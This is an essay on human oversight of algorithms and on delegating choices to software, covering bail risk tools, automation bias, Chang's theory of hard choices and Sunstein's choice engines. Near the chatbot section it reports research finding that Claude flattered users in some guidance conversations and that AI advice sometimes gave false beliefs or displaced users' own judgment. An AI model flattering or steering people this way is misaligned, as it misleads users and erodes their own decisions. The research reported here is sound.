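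The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the tool didn't have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant, released before trial, was accused of a serious violent crime. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more on demographic facts such as race.

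The study's estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who the best 10% are, so it can't support letting only those judges override the tool. It also counts only missed court dates and new arrests, which is fair for bail in that city, where the law limits judges to considering those risks. At sentencing, a judge may have good reasons to depart from a risk score, but such a measure would count those departures as mistakes.

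Angelova and colleagues found that the tool usually did better than the judges, whereas in Wisconsin the judge did better than the PSA. The tools and courts were different, but the results may also differ partly because Angelova and colleagues compared the tool and judges at the same release rate, which the Wisconsin study did not do. The PSA did worse in Wisconsin largely because it recommended cash bail too often. Officials could make those recommendations less frequent by raising the score that triggers them.

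In both randomized trials, seeing the PSA's recommendation changed few decisions. The Wisconsin judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. In Utah, the match rate rose from about 42% to about 48%. The researchers did not detect any reduction in the Wisconsin judge's mistakes when the judge saw the recommendation.

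### Do people trust software too much?

Many people worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when one's own evidence points the other way. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. A person may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or may follow its advice although other evidence contradicts it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong.

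Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of this among judges, who often override risk scores. In one of the studies they review, the scores' influence fell over time. The two findings are compatible because a judge has years of experience with defendants and a settled opinion about whom to release, whereas a police officer looking at two photographs of a stranger has little basis for disagreeing with the computer. Green also accepts that judges often override software, but he argues that they usually do so in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing. Human review can therefore fail when people ignore a good system or trust a bad one.

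Green used this evidence to judge 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on human oversight. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone. Green thinks these are easy to get around, because an agency can add an employee who approves everything. Another 14 emphasise that officials are free to disagree with the software, but officials who disagree often make things worse. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it clearly. (What counts as meaningful in law is a question for courts and regulators.)

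Green's larger worry is that a promise of human review makes people comfortable with software they should have rejected. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and the county defended it partly by saying that staff could use their own discretion. If such a tool makes a serious mistake, its seller and the agency can blame the employee who failed to catch it. Green wants agencies to show that a tool is suitable and that the planned review works, and then to get public approval, before they use the tool.

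The evidence since then mostly supports Green, but it doesn't justify giving up on reviewers. In Angelova and colleagues' study, one in ten judges improved on the tool. Green himself cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of their tool's errors. It would therefore be useful to ask what allows some reviewers to help.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose that a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, corrects 30 of the errors, and also overturns 45 decisions that were right. The number of errors is now

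100 − 30 + 45 = 115.

The reviewer has made things worse without being careless or unskilled, because there are nine times as many right decisions to spoil as wrong ones to correct. Overturning 75 decisions at random would have corrected only 7.5 errors on average and raised the total number of errors to 160, so the reviewer did much better than chance.

The reviewer overturned 30% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, and so was six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. With 900 right decisions and 100 wrong ones, that ratio must be more than nine for review to improve accuracy. If the system made only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the ratio would have to be more than 49. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the software improves.

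The calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad. If each of the 30 corrected errors would have kept an innocent person in jail, and each of the 45 new ones caused a short delay, the review was worth it. An agency has to decide how much each kind of error matters before it can tell whether its reviewers are helping.

Review can also help with shared errors even when it doesn't improve average accuracy. In the example of five banks using one model, a good applicant had a 10% chance of being rejected by all five. If each bank had a reviewer who independently caught 30% of wrongful rejections, that chance would fall to 0.1 × 0.7⁵, or about 1.7%. This only works if the reviewers form their own opinions, because if they all see the same score and it sways them in the same way, the applicant is hardly better off.

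### Time, information and authority

Reviewers need enough time to find what the system missed. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that this problem can't be solved at scale, because an institution with enough staff to review every decision properly wouldn't need the software.

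That argument is strong against reviewing every case, but institutions can review some cases more carefully than others. Suppose the system in the example can mark its 200 least certain cases, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. A reviewer who is no better than before corrects 30% of the 60 errors, which is 18, and wrongly overturns 5% of the other 140 decisions, which is 7. The total falls to 100 − 18 + 7 = 89. Reviewing 1,000 cases for five minutes each takes about 83 hours. Spending the same hours on only 200 cases would allow 25 minutes for each, and the reviewer would probably do better with the extra time. But the 40 errors among the cases the system did not mark would get no review, so the people affected need a way to ask for one.

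Reviewers also need information that the system doesn't have. Someone who sees only the score and the facts behind it has little to add except noise. A reviewer of loan applications might phone the applicant and learn that two missed payments happened during a stay in hospital. Forming an opinion before seeing the system's answer should help too, since an opinion formed afterwards may just repeat it. Reviewers should also learn how their earlier overrides turned out. The online volunteers who nearly matched COMPAS had this kind of feedback, whereas a bail judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done.

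Finally, reviewers need the authority to say no. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) discusses a September 2026 report in which a British parliamentary committee said that having a human in the loop isn't enough, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have real permission and practical power to act in the time available. An employee whose manager questions every override will soon stop overriding the algorithm. Clyde gives the example of content moderators on social networks, who work quickly through the posts that software sends them, apply rules that somebody else wrote, and are responsible for decisions they have little power over.

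What a reviewer needs also depends on the job. Crick draws on *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof and colleagues, who point out that institutions put people into automated systems for different purposes. A person may be there to correct mistakes, justify decisions, take responsibility for them, slow the process down, or help the public deal with the system. A receptionist who explains a decision kindly may be doing the last of these jobs well without being able to correct anything. Problems arise when an institution hires someone for one of these jobs and tells the public they are doing another.

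### When a person only seems to decide

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that it matters whether a person seems to be involved in a decision as well as whether one is, which gives four possibilities. They call a machine that passes for a person "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for a new object that imitates an old one.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
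|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a doctor uses imaging software to make a diagnosis | Skeuomorphic humanity: a chatbot passes for a member of staff |
| **No person seems to be involved** | Faux automation: someone far away steers a robot that appears to drive itself | Full automation: a lottery draws the winners |

As Green notes, an employee who approves every output belongs in the same category as the chatbot, because the public sees a human decision where there isn't one. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect companies and agencies to create this impression deliberately, since people may refuse to use a system that seems to have no people involved. Faux automation instead lets a company sell a product as automatic while people do the work, in the hope that the technology catches up.

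People find a decision harder to challenge when they are wrong about whether a person or a machine made it. A loan applicant who believes that an employee read the file may write a letter about a difficult year, when correcting a wrong date in the data would have helped. Such mistakes also confuse public debate. Voters who think that officials decide who gets a benefit may never ask whether they want software to do it. Others may think that a system is fully automated and not realise how much it depends on badly paid workers.

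An institution could reduce the confusion by publishing how often its reviewers change a decision and how often they are right. The first figure alone could mislead people, because a reviewer who overturns nothing may be approving everything without reading it or may have had a batch with no errors. The reviewer who overturned 75 decisions in the example would look conscientious, although the system made fewer mistakes without review.

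## Why make the large choices of one's own life oneself?

Researchers can say that a bail judge made a mistake because courts learn whether released defendants come back. People don't get comparable evidence about whether they chose the right career. Someone who became an accountant may like the job and still never know how life as a musician would have gone. If one career was better, software with enough information might have identified it, and it would be odd to refuse the help. The case for making such choices oneself is much stronger if, in some of them, no option is better than the others.

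### Two tests that fail

The philosopher Atay Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, makes that case after rejecting two simpler ways of deciding what to delegate. One goes by the stakes, so that software may choose the toothpaste but not the spouse. Kozlovski objects that people already let software trade stocks and drive cars, where a mistake can cost a fortune or a life. High stakes therefore can't be enough to keep a decision human. (They may still matter in combination with something else.)

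The other test lets people keep personal decisions and hand over those that call for impartiality. Kozlovski thinks this fails for both kinds of decision. If there is a correct answer to which job suits someone best, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision is personal. And some impersonal decisions may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce medical care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

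His objection to the personal test is a little hasty, because it assumes the only point of choosing a job is to end up in the right one. John Stuart Mill thought that people also develop by exercising their own judgment, which would be a reason to choose for oneself even when software chooses better. But that reason has to be weighed against the disadvantages of a worse job. Kozlovski wants an argument that applies even if software becomes better than people at every question that has an answer.

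### An accountant, a musician and $500

He finds one in the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose someone can become an accountant or a musician and cares about only two things, financial security and artistic pleasure. Accounting offers more security and music more pleasure. Some versions of this choice are easy, for example if the accounting job takes only ten hours a week. In many others the person thinks hard and still can't call either job better.

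It is tempting to conclude that the jobs are equally good. Kozlovski tests this by adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the general form of the argument, and for these two jobs it goes as follows:

1. The accounting job is neither better nor worse than the music job.
2. The accounting job with an extra $500 is better than the accounting job without it.
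3. The accounting job with an extra $500 is still not better than the music job.
4. If the two original jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, and the raise would settle the choice. By step 3 it doesn't, so they are not equally good.
5. The accounting job is therefore not better than the music job, not worse, and not equally good.

All the steps have to use the same standard, such as how good each job is as a career for this person. The argument would fail at step 3 for two piles of cash, because if neither pile is bigger, adding a dollar to one makes it the bigger pile.

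Chang says that options like these are *on a par*, which means they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She explains this by separating the size of a difference from its direction. If one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. If the two are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, there is a difference, but it favours neither. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is well written but repeats the lectures.

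There are other possible explanations, and the one that matters most for software is that the person may not know enough about the two careers. Chang replies with an example. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still isn't tastier than the sorbet. The taster already has all the information about what tastes better to them, so more data wouldn't help. Chang thinks careers can work the same way. This is less certain, because nobody can try forty years of accounting before choosing it, and real career choices usually involve a lot of ignorance too. But Chang claims only that removing the ignorance wouldn't always remove the difficulty.

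Kozlovski attributes the difficulty to the lack of a single scale for measuring both security and pleasure. Chang rightly rejects this explanation, because people can rank things that share no unit. Nobody has a unit for both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement is clearly worth more.

A recommender that gives each job a single score can't represent options on a par. Suppose it scores the accounting job at 70. A higher score for the music job would rank it as better, a lower score would rank it as worse, and a score of exactly 70 would rank the two as equal. The person has already rejected all three rankings. A more careful program could give each job a range of scores and report that the ranges overlap. That report would be accurate, but the program would have no better job to recommend, however much data it had.

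### Picking and committing

A program could still pick one of the jobs, at random or by copying what similar people did, but on Chang's theory this would leave out the person's own commitment. Most reasons, she says, come from facts outside a person's will, such as a job's salary. When those reasons leave two options on a par, a person can create a further reason by committing to something about one of them. Someone who commits to the excitement of music then has more reason to be a musician, while another person in the same position could commit to security and have more reason to be an accountant. Kozlovski compares people facing ordinary choices to detectives looking for an answer that already exists, and people facing hard choices to authors.

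Software can't make a commitment for someone, because a commitment in Chang's sense takes place entirely within a person's own will. Chang contrasts it with a promise, which needs another person to receive it. An AI agent with the right permissions could accept the accounting job, sign the contract and give notice to the old employer, since these are all dealings with other people. Likewise, a friend with power of attorney can sell someone's house but can't resolve on their behalf to care more about money than about music.

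Kozlovski concludes that people who delegate hard choices damage their own agency and become "marionettes". Chang doesn't go that far. In her view, a person facing options on a par may commit to one or may *drift*, which means taking one without standing behind anything about it. Her example is someone who becomes a lawyer because it is the easiest path or would please their parents. Drifting is rational, because the other reasons don't favour either option. Someone who lets a program pick between the two jobs is drifting, so the theory doesn't show that they have made a mistake, though they have passed up a chance to decide for themselves what kind of person they will be. Drifting through one such choice may not matter much, but someone who drifted through all of them would have had very little say in their own life.

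The theory also doesn't distinguish large choices from small ones. Chang says that haircuts and toaster ovens can be on a par too, and hardly anyone loses much by letting software pick the toaster. Explaining why large choices are different therefore requires considering the stakes, which Kozlovski dismissed. When options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, and that commitment is worth making oneself when a large part of a life depends on it. A career affects where people live, whom they meet and what they come to enjoy, and few purchases do that.

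The most doubtful step is the claim that a person can create a reason simply by willing it. Chang allows that someone can drop a commitment a moment after making it, and a reason that a person can cancel at any time seems to count for little. But much of the argument holds without this step. Even if caring about music creates no new reason, a musician who cares about it has a different working life from one who chose the career because a program recommended it.

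### Could "better" just be vague?

The philosopher John Broome has a simpler explanation of why the $500 settles nothing. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, he argues that the word "better" is merely vague in cases like this. Other comparisons work the same way. A reddish purple may seem neither redder nor less red than a reddish orange, yet the two don't seem equally red. Few people would conclude that colours can stand in a fourth relation besides redder, less red and equally red.

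Suppose, for example, that the person would clearly prefer music if accounting paid $40,000 and accounting if it paid $150,000. Somewhere between the two, accounting becomes the better job, but no exact salary marks the change, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't. If the blurred range runs from $70,000 to $100,000, a raise from $80,000 to $80,500 stays within it and so doesn't settle which job is better. Explaining this doesn't require a fourth way of comparing jobs.

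Broome offers two arguments for this view but says neither is conclusive, and philosophers still disagree about it. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about such choices, without using a logical principle that Broome relied on. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out the other possibility and builds a model that allows both.

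Chang replies that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If it is indeterminate which job is better, a person can always choose arbitrarily. That seems fine for deciding whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, but few people would flip a coin to choose a career. A defender of Broome could answer that people are reluctant to flip a coin because so much depends on the result, and because they can't be sure that it really is indeterminate which job is better. This reluctance is weak evidence for a new relation between values.

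This dispute matters less for delegation than it may seem. Broome's view also implies that more data won't always reveal the better job, because inside the blurred range there is no hidden fact for software to find. His view does weaken the claim that the person has to commit, since a line drawn by a program would be as permissible as any other. But a program that draws the line at $75,000 sets how much music is worth to this person. Someone who lets it do so in one choice after another is letting it set their goals as well as pick their options.

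### Parents, doctors and recommendations

People let others make large choices for them long before software existed. Some marry a person their parents chose, and many have an operation because a doctor advised it. If delegation damages agency, these people seem to have damaged theirs, which is hard to believe. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use the chatbot Claude. They note that children are right to defer to parents and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. In their view, deference does harm when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values.

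The part of this objection about doctors is easier to answer. Many of the questions on which patients defer to doctors have factual answers, such as how likely an operation is to succeed. Whether a longer life in pain is better than a shorter one without it is a different kind of question, and medical ethics largely leaves it to the patient. Software could take over much of the doctor's role and still leave that decision to the patient.

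Parents are a harder case, because they do give opinions on whom to marry and what work to do. A son who joins the family firm may have committed himself to his family, which is something about the job he can stand behind. Another son may join because it was less trouble than arguing. Chang would call only the second a drifter, though an outsider couldn't tell them apart. So a person can defer to someone and still make a commitment, and Kozlovski's conclusion is too broad. Parents still differ from a program. People commit to their family ties, and parents, unlike a company that sells career advice, usually have to live with the consequences of their advice.

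A person can also commit to a recommended option. Suppose a program recommends music, and the person thinks about it, finds that music matters more to them than security, and takes the job for that reason. This is consistent with Chang's theory. She says that someone can commit to building a life with a person who had been only a casual fling, so it shouldn't matter that the idea came from a program. A rough test of commitment is to imagine that the program changes its recommendation the next day without giving a new reason. Someone who would stay with music was relying on something about music rather than on the program. The person must also have known about the accounting job. If the program showed them only music, they could embrace it but couldn't have chosen it over accounting.

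This leaves a narrower conclusion than Kozlovski's, though I think a more defensible one would be hard to find in his argument.

Software can inform a hard choice and even suggest an answer, as long as the person knows the alternatives and comes to endorse something about the option they choose.

### What people want to hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area, such as booking a trip or getting support when distressed, and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for creative work (1.93) and mental health (1.51). People wanted AI to do none of the task in 32% of answers about mental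 health and 10% of answers about travel.

This seems to support Kozlovski, but another result doesn't. Participants also rated how much each task affected their long-term well-being or identity. If they reasoned as he does, they should want to keep the tasks that shape who they are. After adjustment for trust, expected savings, area of life and other factors, each additional point on this measure went with only 0.012 points more desired automation, which was not distinguishable from zero. Each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling did reduce desired automation, by 0.077 points, but trust in the AI had an effect about six times as large in the other direction.

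The identity result is weaker evidence than it seems. The question combined identity with well-being, and the adjustment for area of life removed the large gap between travel and mental health, where identity might have mattered most. The tasks were hypothetical everyday ones, very different from choosing a spouse, and 88% of respondents described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that people already draw the line where Kozlovski would.

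When people described how they wanted the AI to work, they asked for help or collaboration in 66% of their answers and asked it to carry out the task in 48%, with both requests in 26%. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want AI to do much of the work while keeping the final say themselves. But respondents explicitly asked for approval, choice or a power to override in only 8.8% of answers. One, for example, wanted to approve every appointment before the AI confirmed it. Respondents who didn't ask for such power may have taken it for granted or not cared about it.

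### Speaking for patients who can't decide

Some people can't make a large choice when the time comes. Advance care planning lets people record beforehand which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. Otherwise the decision usually falls to relatives, who misstate the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026). Medical ethicists have discussed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would use what similar people say they want to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose.

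Sim and colleagues built an AI agent on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train it to speak for them. Participants told it what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart in each of five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. They saw the agent's recommendations only after making their own decisions.

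Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. That figure overstates how well it predicted them. The agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen in 19 cases, and in nine of those the person came round to its view. It therefore matched people's own choices in 56 cases, or about 75%. A rule that knew nothing about anyone, and simply said yes to resuscitation for the treatable infection and no in the other four situations, would have matched 52. (The rule has the benefit of hindsight, but the comparison suggests that knowing each person's values added little.)

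The nine reversals could mean that the agent understood people better than they understood themselves. One participant said that it "give[s] me words that describe what I'm feeling". The reversals could also mean that a fluent explanation swayed people who hadn't made up their minds. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference during the session. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. If the options were on a par for some participants, those participants may have had no settled wish for the agent to predict, and its recommendation may have helped to create one.

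The argument from commitment is weaker for an unconscious patient than for someone choosing a career. The patient can't commit to anything now, so software takes no choice away from them, and the alternative is a relative or doctor who may guess worse. Software can, however, carry out a commitment the patient made earlier. One participant, a widow, wanted resuscitation in most of the situations, although she knew it seldom works, because her children would feel less guilty if someone had tried. A program that predicted her choice from her medical prospects would probably have missed this. If she had never thought about it, a prediction might still be the best guide available, but she would not have made the decision herself.

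### Asking a chatbot what to do

Many people already ask software about large choices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 26% were about work and careers and 12% were about relationships.

In 9% of the conversations in which people asked for guidance, and 25% of those about relationships, Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the person more than the facts justified. Sycophancy is a particular problem when options are on a par. Someone who mentions leaning towards music may hear that music sounds right and mistake this agreement for independent advice. Training can reduce it. In tests on difficult conversations about relationships, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic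 half as often as the model before it.

People also say that they act on such advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 participants in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice. For severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, the figure was 60%, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Their well-being did not improve. However, following advice isn't the same as giving up the choice, since the AI may have recommended what some people already meant to do. People also seem to pay attention to the reasons given for advice. In an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it justified the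 advice badly.

Sharma and colleagues looked for cases in which people had given up more than they wanted to. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk of giving someone false beliefs, replacing the person's moral judgments with the AI's, or leading the person to hand over actions that ought to express their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

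Some users asked Claude for every message to send to a romantic partner, over 50 or more exchanges, and sent its words almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. This is close to what Kozlovski fears, since they didn't recognise themselves in what they had done. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600 conversations (0.018%). The true figure is probably higher, because they could count only people who expressed regret in the same conversation.

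The 8% figure is less certain. It measures the risk of harm rather than actual harm, and it depends on Claude's ability to tell mild cases from moderate ones. When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level of each other, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could still have confused many mild and moderate cases.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to the average one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes want to defer, which Chang's theory would permit. But the users who regretted their messages had also asked for them, so approval at the time is poor evidence that someone will later recognise the choice as their own. A company that trained its software mainly on such ratings could end up encouraging people to hand over these choices.

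## Can software steer consumers and leave them free?

Shopping is usually easier to delegate than choosing a career. If one fridge costs less to buy and run than another, and is no worse in any other way, software can identify it as the better one. Sunstein thinks software could also correct the mistakes people make when they shop, while leaving them free to buy whatever they like. In *Brave new world?* (2025), he calls such software a choice engine. An ordinary search filter can list laptops that cost under $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours. A choice engine would also supply information the shopper lacks and allow for biases in how the shopper uses it.

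Sunstein is most interested in mistakes that create internalities, which are harms that people's choices cause to their own future selves. (Economists call harms to others, such as pollution, externalities.) A common cause is present bias, which means caring less about one's own future than any reasonable discount rate would justify. A discount rate measures how much less a dollar received next year is worth than one received today. Some discounting is reasonable, because people can invest money they have now and might die before they can spend money they receive later.

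### Labels that help the wrong people

Sunstein's article, first circulated as a draft (2024), begins with policies that treat everyone alike. Governments require calorie labels partly to help people who struggle to control what they eat, but the labels seem to affect other people more. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and people in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing them. Home energy reports save households money on average, but some would pay not to receive them. A label can therefore improve the average diet by making careful eaters more careful, while people who struggle with self-control eat as before and feel ashamed.

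Software could give different people different help. Many American employers already do something like this when they use what they know about workers to choose a retirement plan to enrol them in, and let them switch plans. A plan that suits people in their thirties may not suit people in their sixties, and software with more information could also take account of debts and children.

An engine can steer consumers gently or forcefully. It might label three cars Good, Better and Best, or show one car as "Best For You" and the others only after a click. When someone picks a plan with high fees, it might show an "Are you sure?" prompt or require several extra clicks. At the extreme, it could block the choice. Sunstein generally wants people to keep all their options because their tastes differ, but he treats freedom of choice as a presumption that strong evidence of harm could overcome.

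### Two cars

Suppose car A costs $1,000 less than car B but uses $300 more fuel a year, and the buyer will keep the car for five years. The extra fuel costs $1,500, so A costs $500 more in the end. A buyer with present bias might count future fuel at only 60% of its real cost. The extra fuel then feels like $900, less than the $1,000 saved on the price, so A looks like the better deal.

| | Car A | Car B |
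|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Fuel over five years | $7,500 | $6,000 |
| Real total | $27,500 | $27,000 |
| Total with fuel counted at 60% | $24,500 | $24,600 |

The $500 is an internality, a cost the buyer imposes on their future self over the next five years. An engine that showed the real totals would correct the mistake, and the buyer could still choose A.

Some real buyers may count fuel at much less than 60%. Sunstein cites research by Gillingham and colleagues, who found that after misstated fuel-economy ratings were corrected, buyers treated a dollar of future fuel, discounted at 4% a year, as worth only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. At that rate, B's fuel savings are worth about $1,336 today, but such buyers would pay only about $214 to $521 extra for them.

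Much policy depends on whether car buyers really undervalue fuel savings. When the Obama administration set fuel-economy standards, it projected benefits of $633 billion over fifteen years, 84% of which was money drivers would save on fuel. If buyers had already been fully accounting for fuel costs, they had presumably turned down efficient cars for something they liked better, such as size or acceleration, and much of the projected benefit would disappear.

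### Mistake or preference?

The calculation assumed that counting fuel at 60% is a mistake, but it may not be. Suppose another buyer has no savings and would have to borrow the extra $1,000 for car B at 20% interest. For this buyer, the value today of $300 a year for five years is

300/1.2 + 300/1.2² + 300/1.2³ + 300/1.2⁴ + 300/1.2⁵ ≈ $897.

That is almost exactly 60% of $1,500. The buyer chooses A, as the biased buyer does, but for this buyer it is the right choice. A is the better deal for anyone who would have to borrow at more than about 15%. Somebody who plans to scrap the car after three years also faces only $900 in extra fuel costs, and somebody else may simply like A's seats. Software that has only a record of these purchases can't identify which buyers made a mistake.

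Sunstein sets out evidence on both sides. Some studies find that buyers switch to more efficient cars when gasoline prices rise, so they must be paying some attention. In other research, giving people extensive information about fuel economy didn't change which cars they chose, which suggests that ignorance wasn't the problem. But many people buy a standard car when a hybrid would save them money, and no other feature of the standard car readily explains their choice. Buyers might also respond to gasoline prices, which they see every time they fill the tank, and still undervalue an engine they have never used. The US Environmental Protection Agency has defended its standards partly on these grounds, while admitting that it can't show which mistakes buyers are making.

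Some philosophers might doubt that internalities exist. If the John who pays for fuel in three years is a different person from John today, then John today isn't neglecting his own interests when he ignores those bills. Sunstein mentions this view but assumes that a person remains the same person over time. The case for interfering depends little on that assumption, because if the later John were someone else, car A would impose a cost on another person, which is usually a stronger reason to interfere.

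Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, state the problem of telling mistakes from preferences more exactly. They write D(X) for the choice a person in circumstances X actually makes, and D*(X) for the choice that person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. The mistake is the difference between them:

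ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X).

Leaving people alone makes sense if ε is close to zero for everyone. A nudge makes sense if nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Recommending what similar people bought makes sense if their mistakes cancel out, but if most of them neglected fuel, the software will recommend A. Both car buyers give fuel a weight of 60%, which is the D that the software can observe. It has to infer D*. If the first buyer forgot about future bills, D* is 100% and ε is −40 percentage points. For the buyer who would borrow at 20%, D* is about 60% and ε is about zero.

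Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a choice is stable. An engine could show a small random sample of buyers the same fuel cost in different ways, such as $25 a month, $300 a year or $1,500 in all. Buyers who chose car A every time probably meant to. The researchers call the test imperfect. It could miss buyers who make the same mistake however the software words the cost, and it could wrongly flag buyers who switch because they find the cars about equally good.

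It is often simpler to ask people what they want. Ludwig and colleagues describe Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which workers discussed their retirement savings with a financial consultant. The consultant's software usually recommended saving the maximum the plan allowed, but the consultant had noticed that the average worker who heard this did nothing. So the consultant first asked how much more each worker was willing to save, and usually limited the advice to an increase of five percentage points. A single default would have treated all participants alike, but 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase.

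### What the freedom to refuse protects

In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein describes three camps. Coercive paternalists would ban some bad choices, and might take car A off the market. Libertarian paternalists prefer nudges that people can ignore, and might list car B first. Antipaternalists oppose both and would leave the buyer alone. Choice engines appeal to libertarian paternalists because the buyer can always say no. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that choice engines can therefore serve liberal aims, helping people while respecting their autonomy and dignity.

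Consumers must still be able to reject a recommendation easily. Shoppers in the health-plan experiment by Dellaert and colleagues looked at far fewer plans when most of them were a click away. If an engine shows B as "Best For You" and hides A behind a link, many buyers may never find out that A's price is $1,000 lower.

Sunstein also wants governments to update consumer protection law for AI and to examine choice engines for deception and manipulation, since sellers could use the same knowledge of people's biases to exploit them. He would consider restrictions on hidden fees and on dominated options, which are worse than some other option in at least one way and better in none. He warns that an engine may have too little information about a shopper's tastes, or may itself be biased, as language models sometimes are.

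These rules would protect buyers from a car that cost more than B, used more fuel and had no offsetting advantage. They wouldn't settle the choice between A and B, because A is cheaper to buy. Even software that doesn't mislead buyers and has no hidden fees must give future fuel costs some weight, and whoever sets that weight largely decides between the two cars.

### Mill's two arguments

Whether choice engines leave people free enough depends on why freedom of choice matters. John Stuart Mill gave two reasons in *On Liberty* (1859). Brendan McCord separates them in *Brave New Nudge* (2026), an essay for the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI.

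Mill argues that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, so an official who interferes has to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. This argument gets weaker as software collects more data about people. Software with access to someone's bank account and driving record may predict their fuel bill better than they can, though those records may not show that they hope to move closer to work.

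Mill's other argument concerns what choosing does to the chooser. He thought that people's mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Someone who always follows custom gets no practice in working out what is best. McCord points out that this argument survives even if the software knows better, because it never depended on people choosing well. According to McCord, Sunstein himself remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge but "the music is romantic", and then deals only with the words. (McCord thinks he reads the economist Friedrich Hayek too narrowly as well.)

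McCord imagines a woman who accepts an engine's advice and gets a better car than she would have picked herself. Doing this once hardly matters. But if she does it with every significant choice for ten years, she may no longer have the judgment to know when to refuse the engine's advice, even though she is still free to refuse it. She would also be badly prepared for an engine designed to take advantage of her.

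McCord also objects that the software replaces the person in deciding what counts as "better." Sunstein wants engines to recommend what people would choose if they had enough information and no biases. But someone has to decide which of a person's habits are biases. If the engine treats the 60% weight on fuel as a bias, it will recommend B and report that the buyer is better off. McCord thinks the buyer will adopt the engine's standard and feel more rational for it.

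The software doesn't have to set the standard, as McCord suggests it does. An engine could display the weight it puts on fuel and let the buyer change it. But people often leave such settings alone, and a buyer who doesn't understand the weight can't usefully choose it. McCord's objection is therefore strong against an engine that hides its assumptions but weaker against one that explains them.

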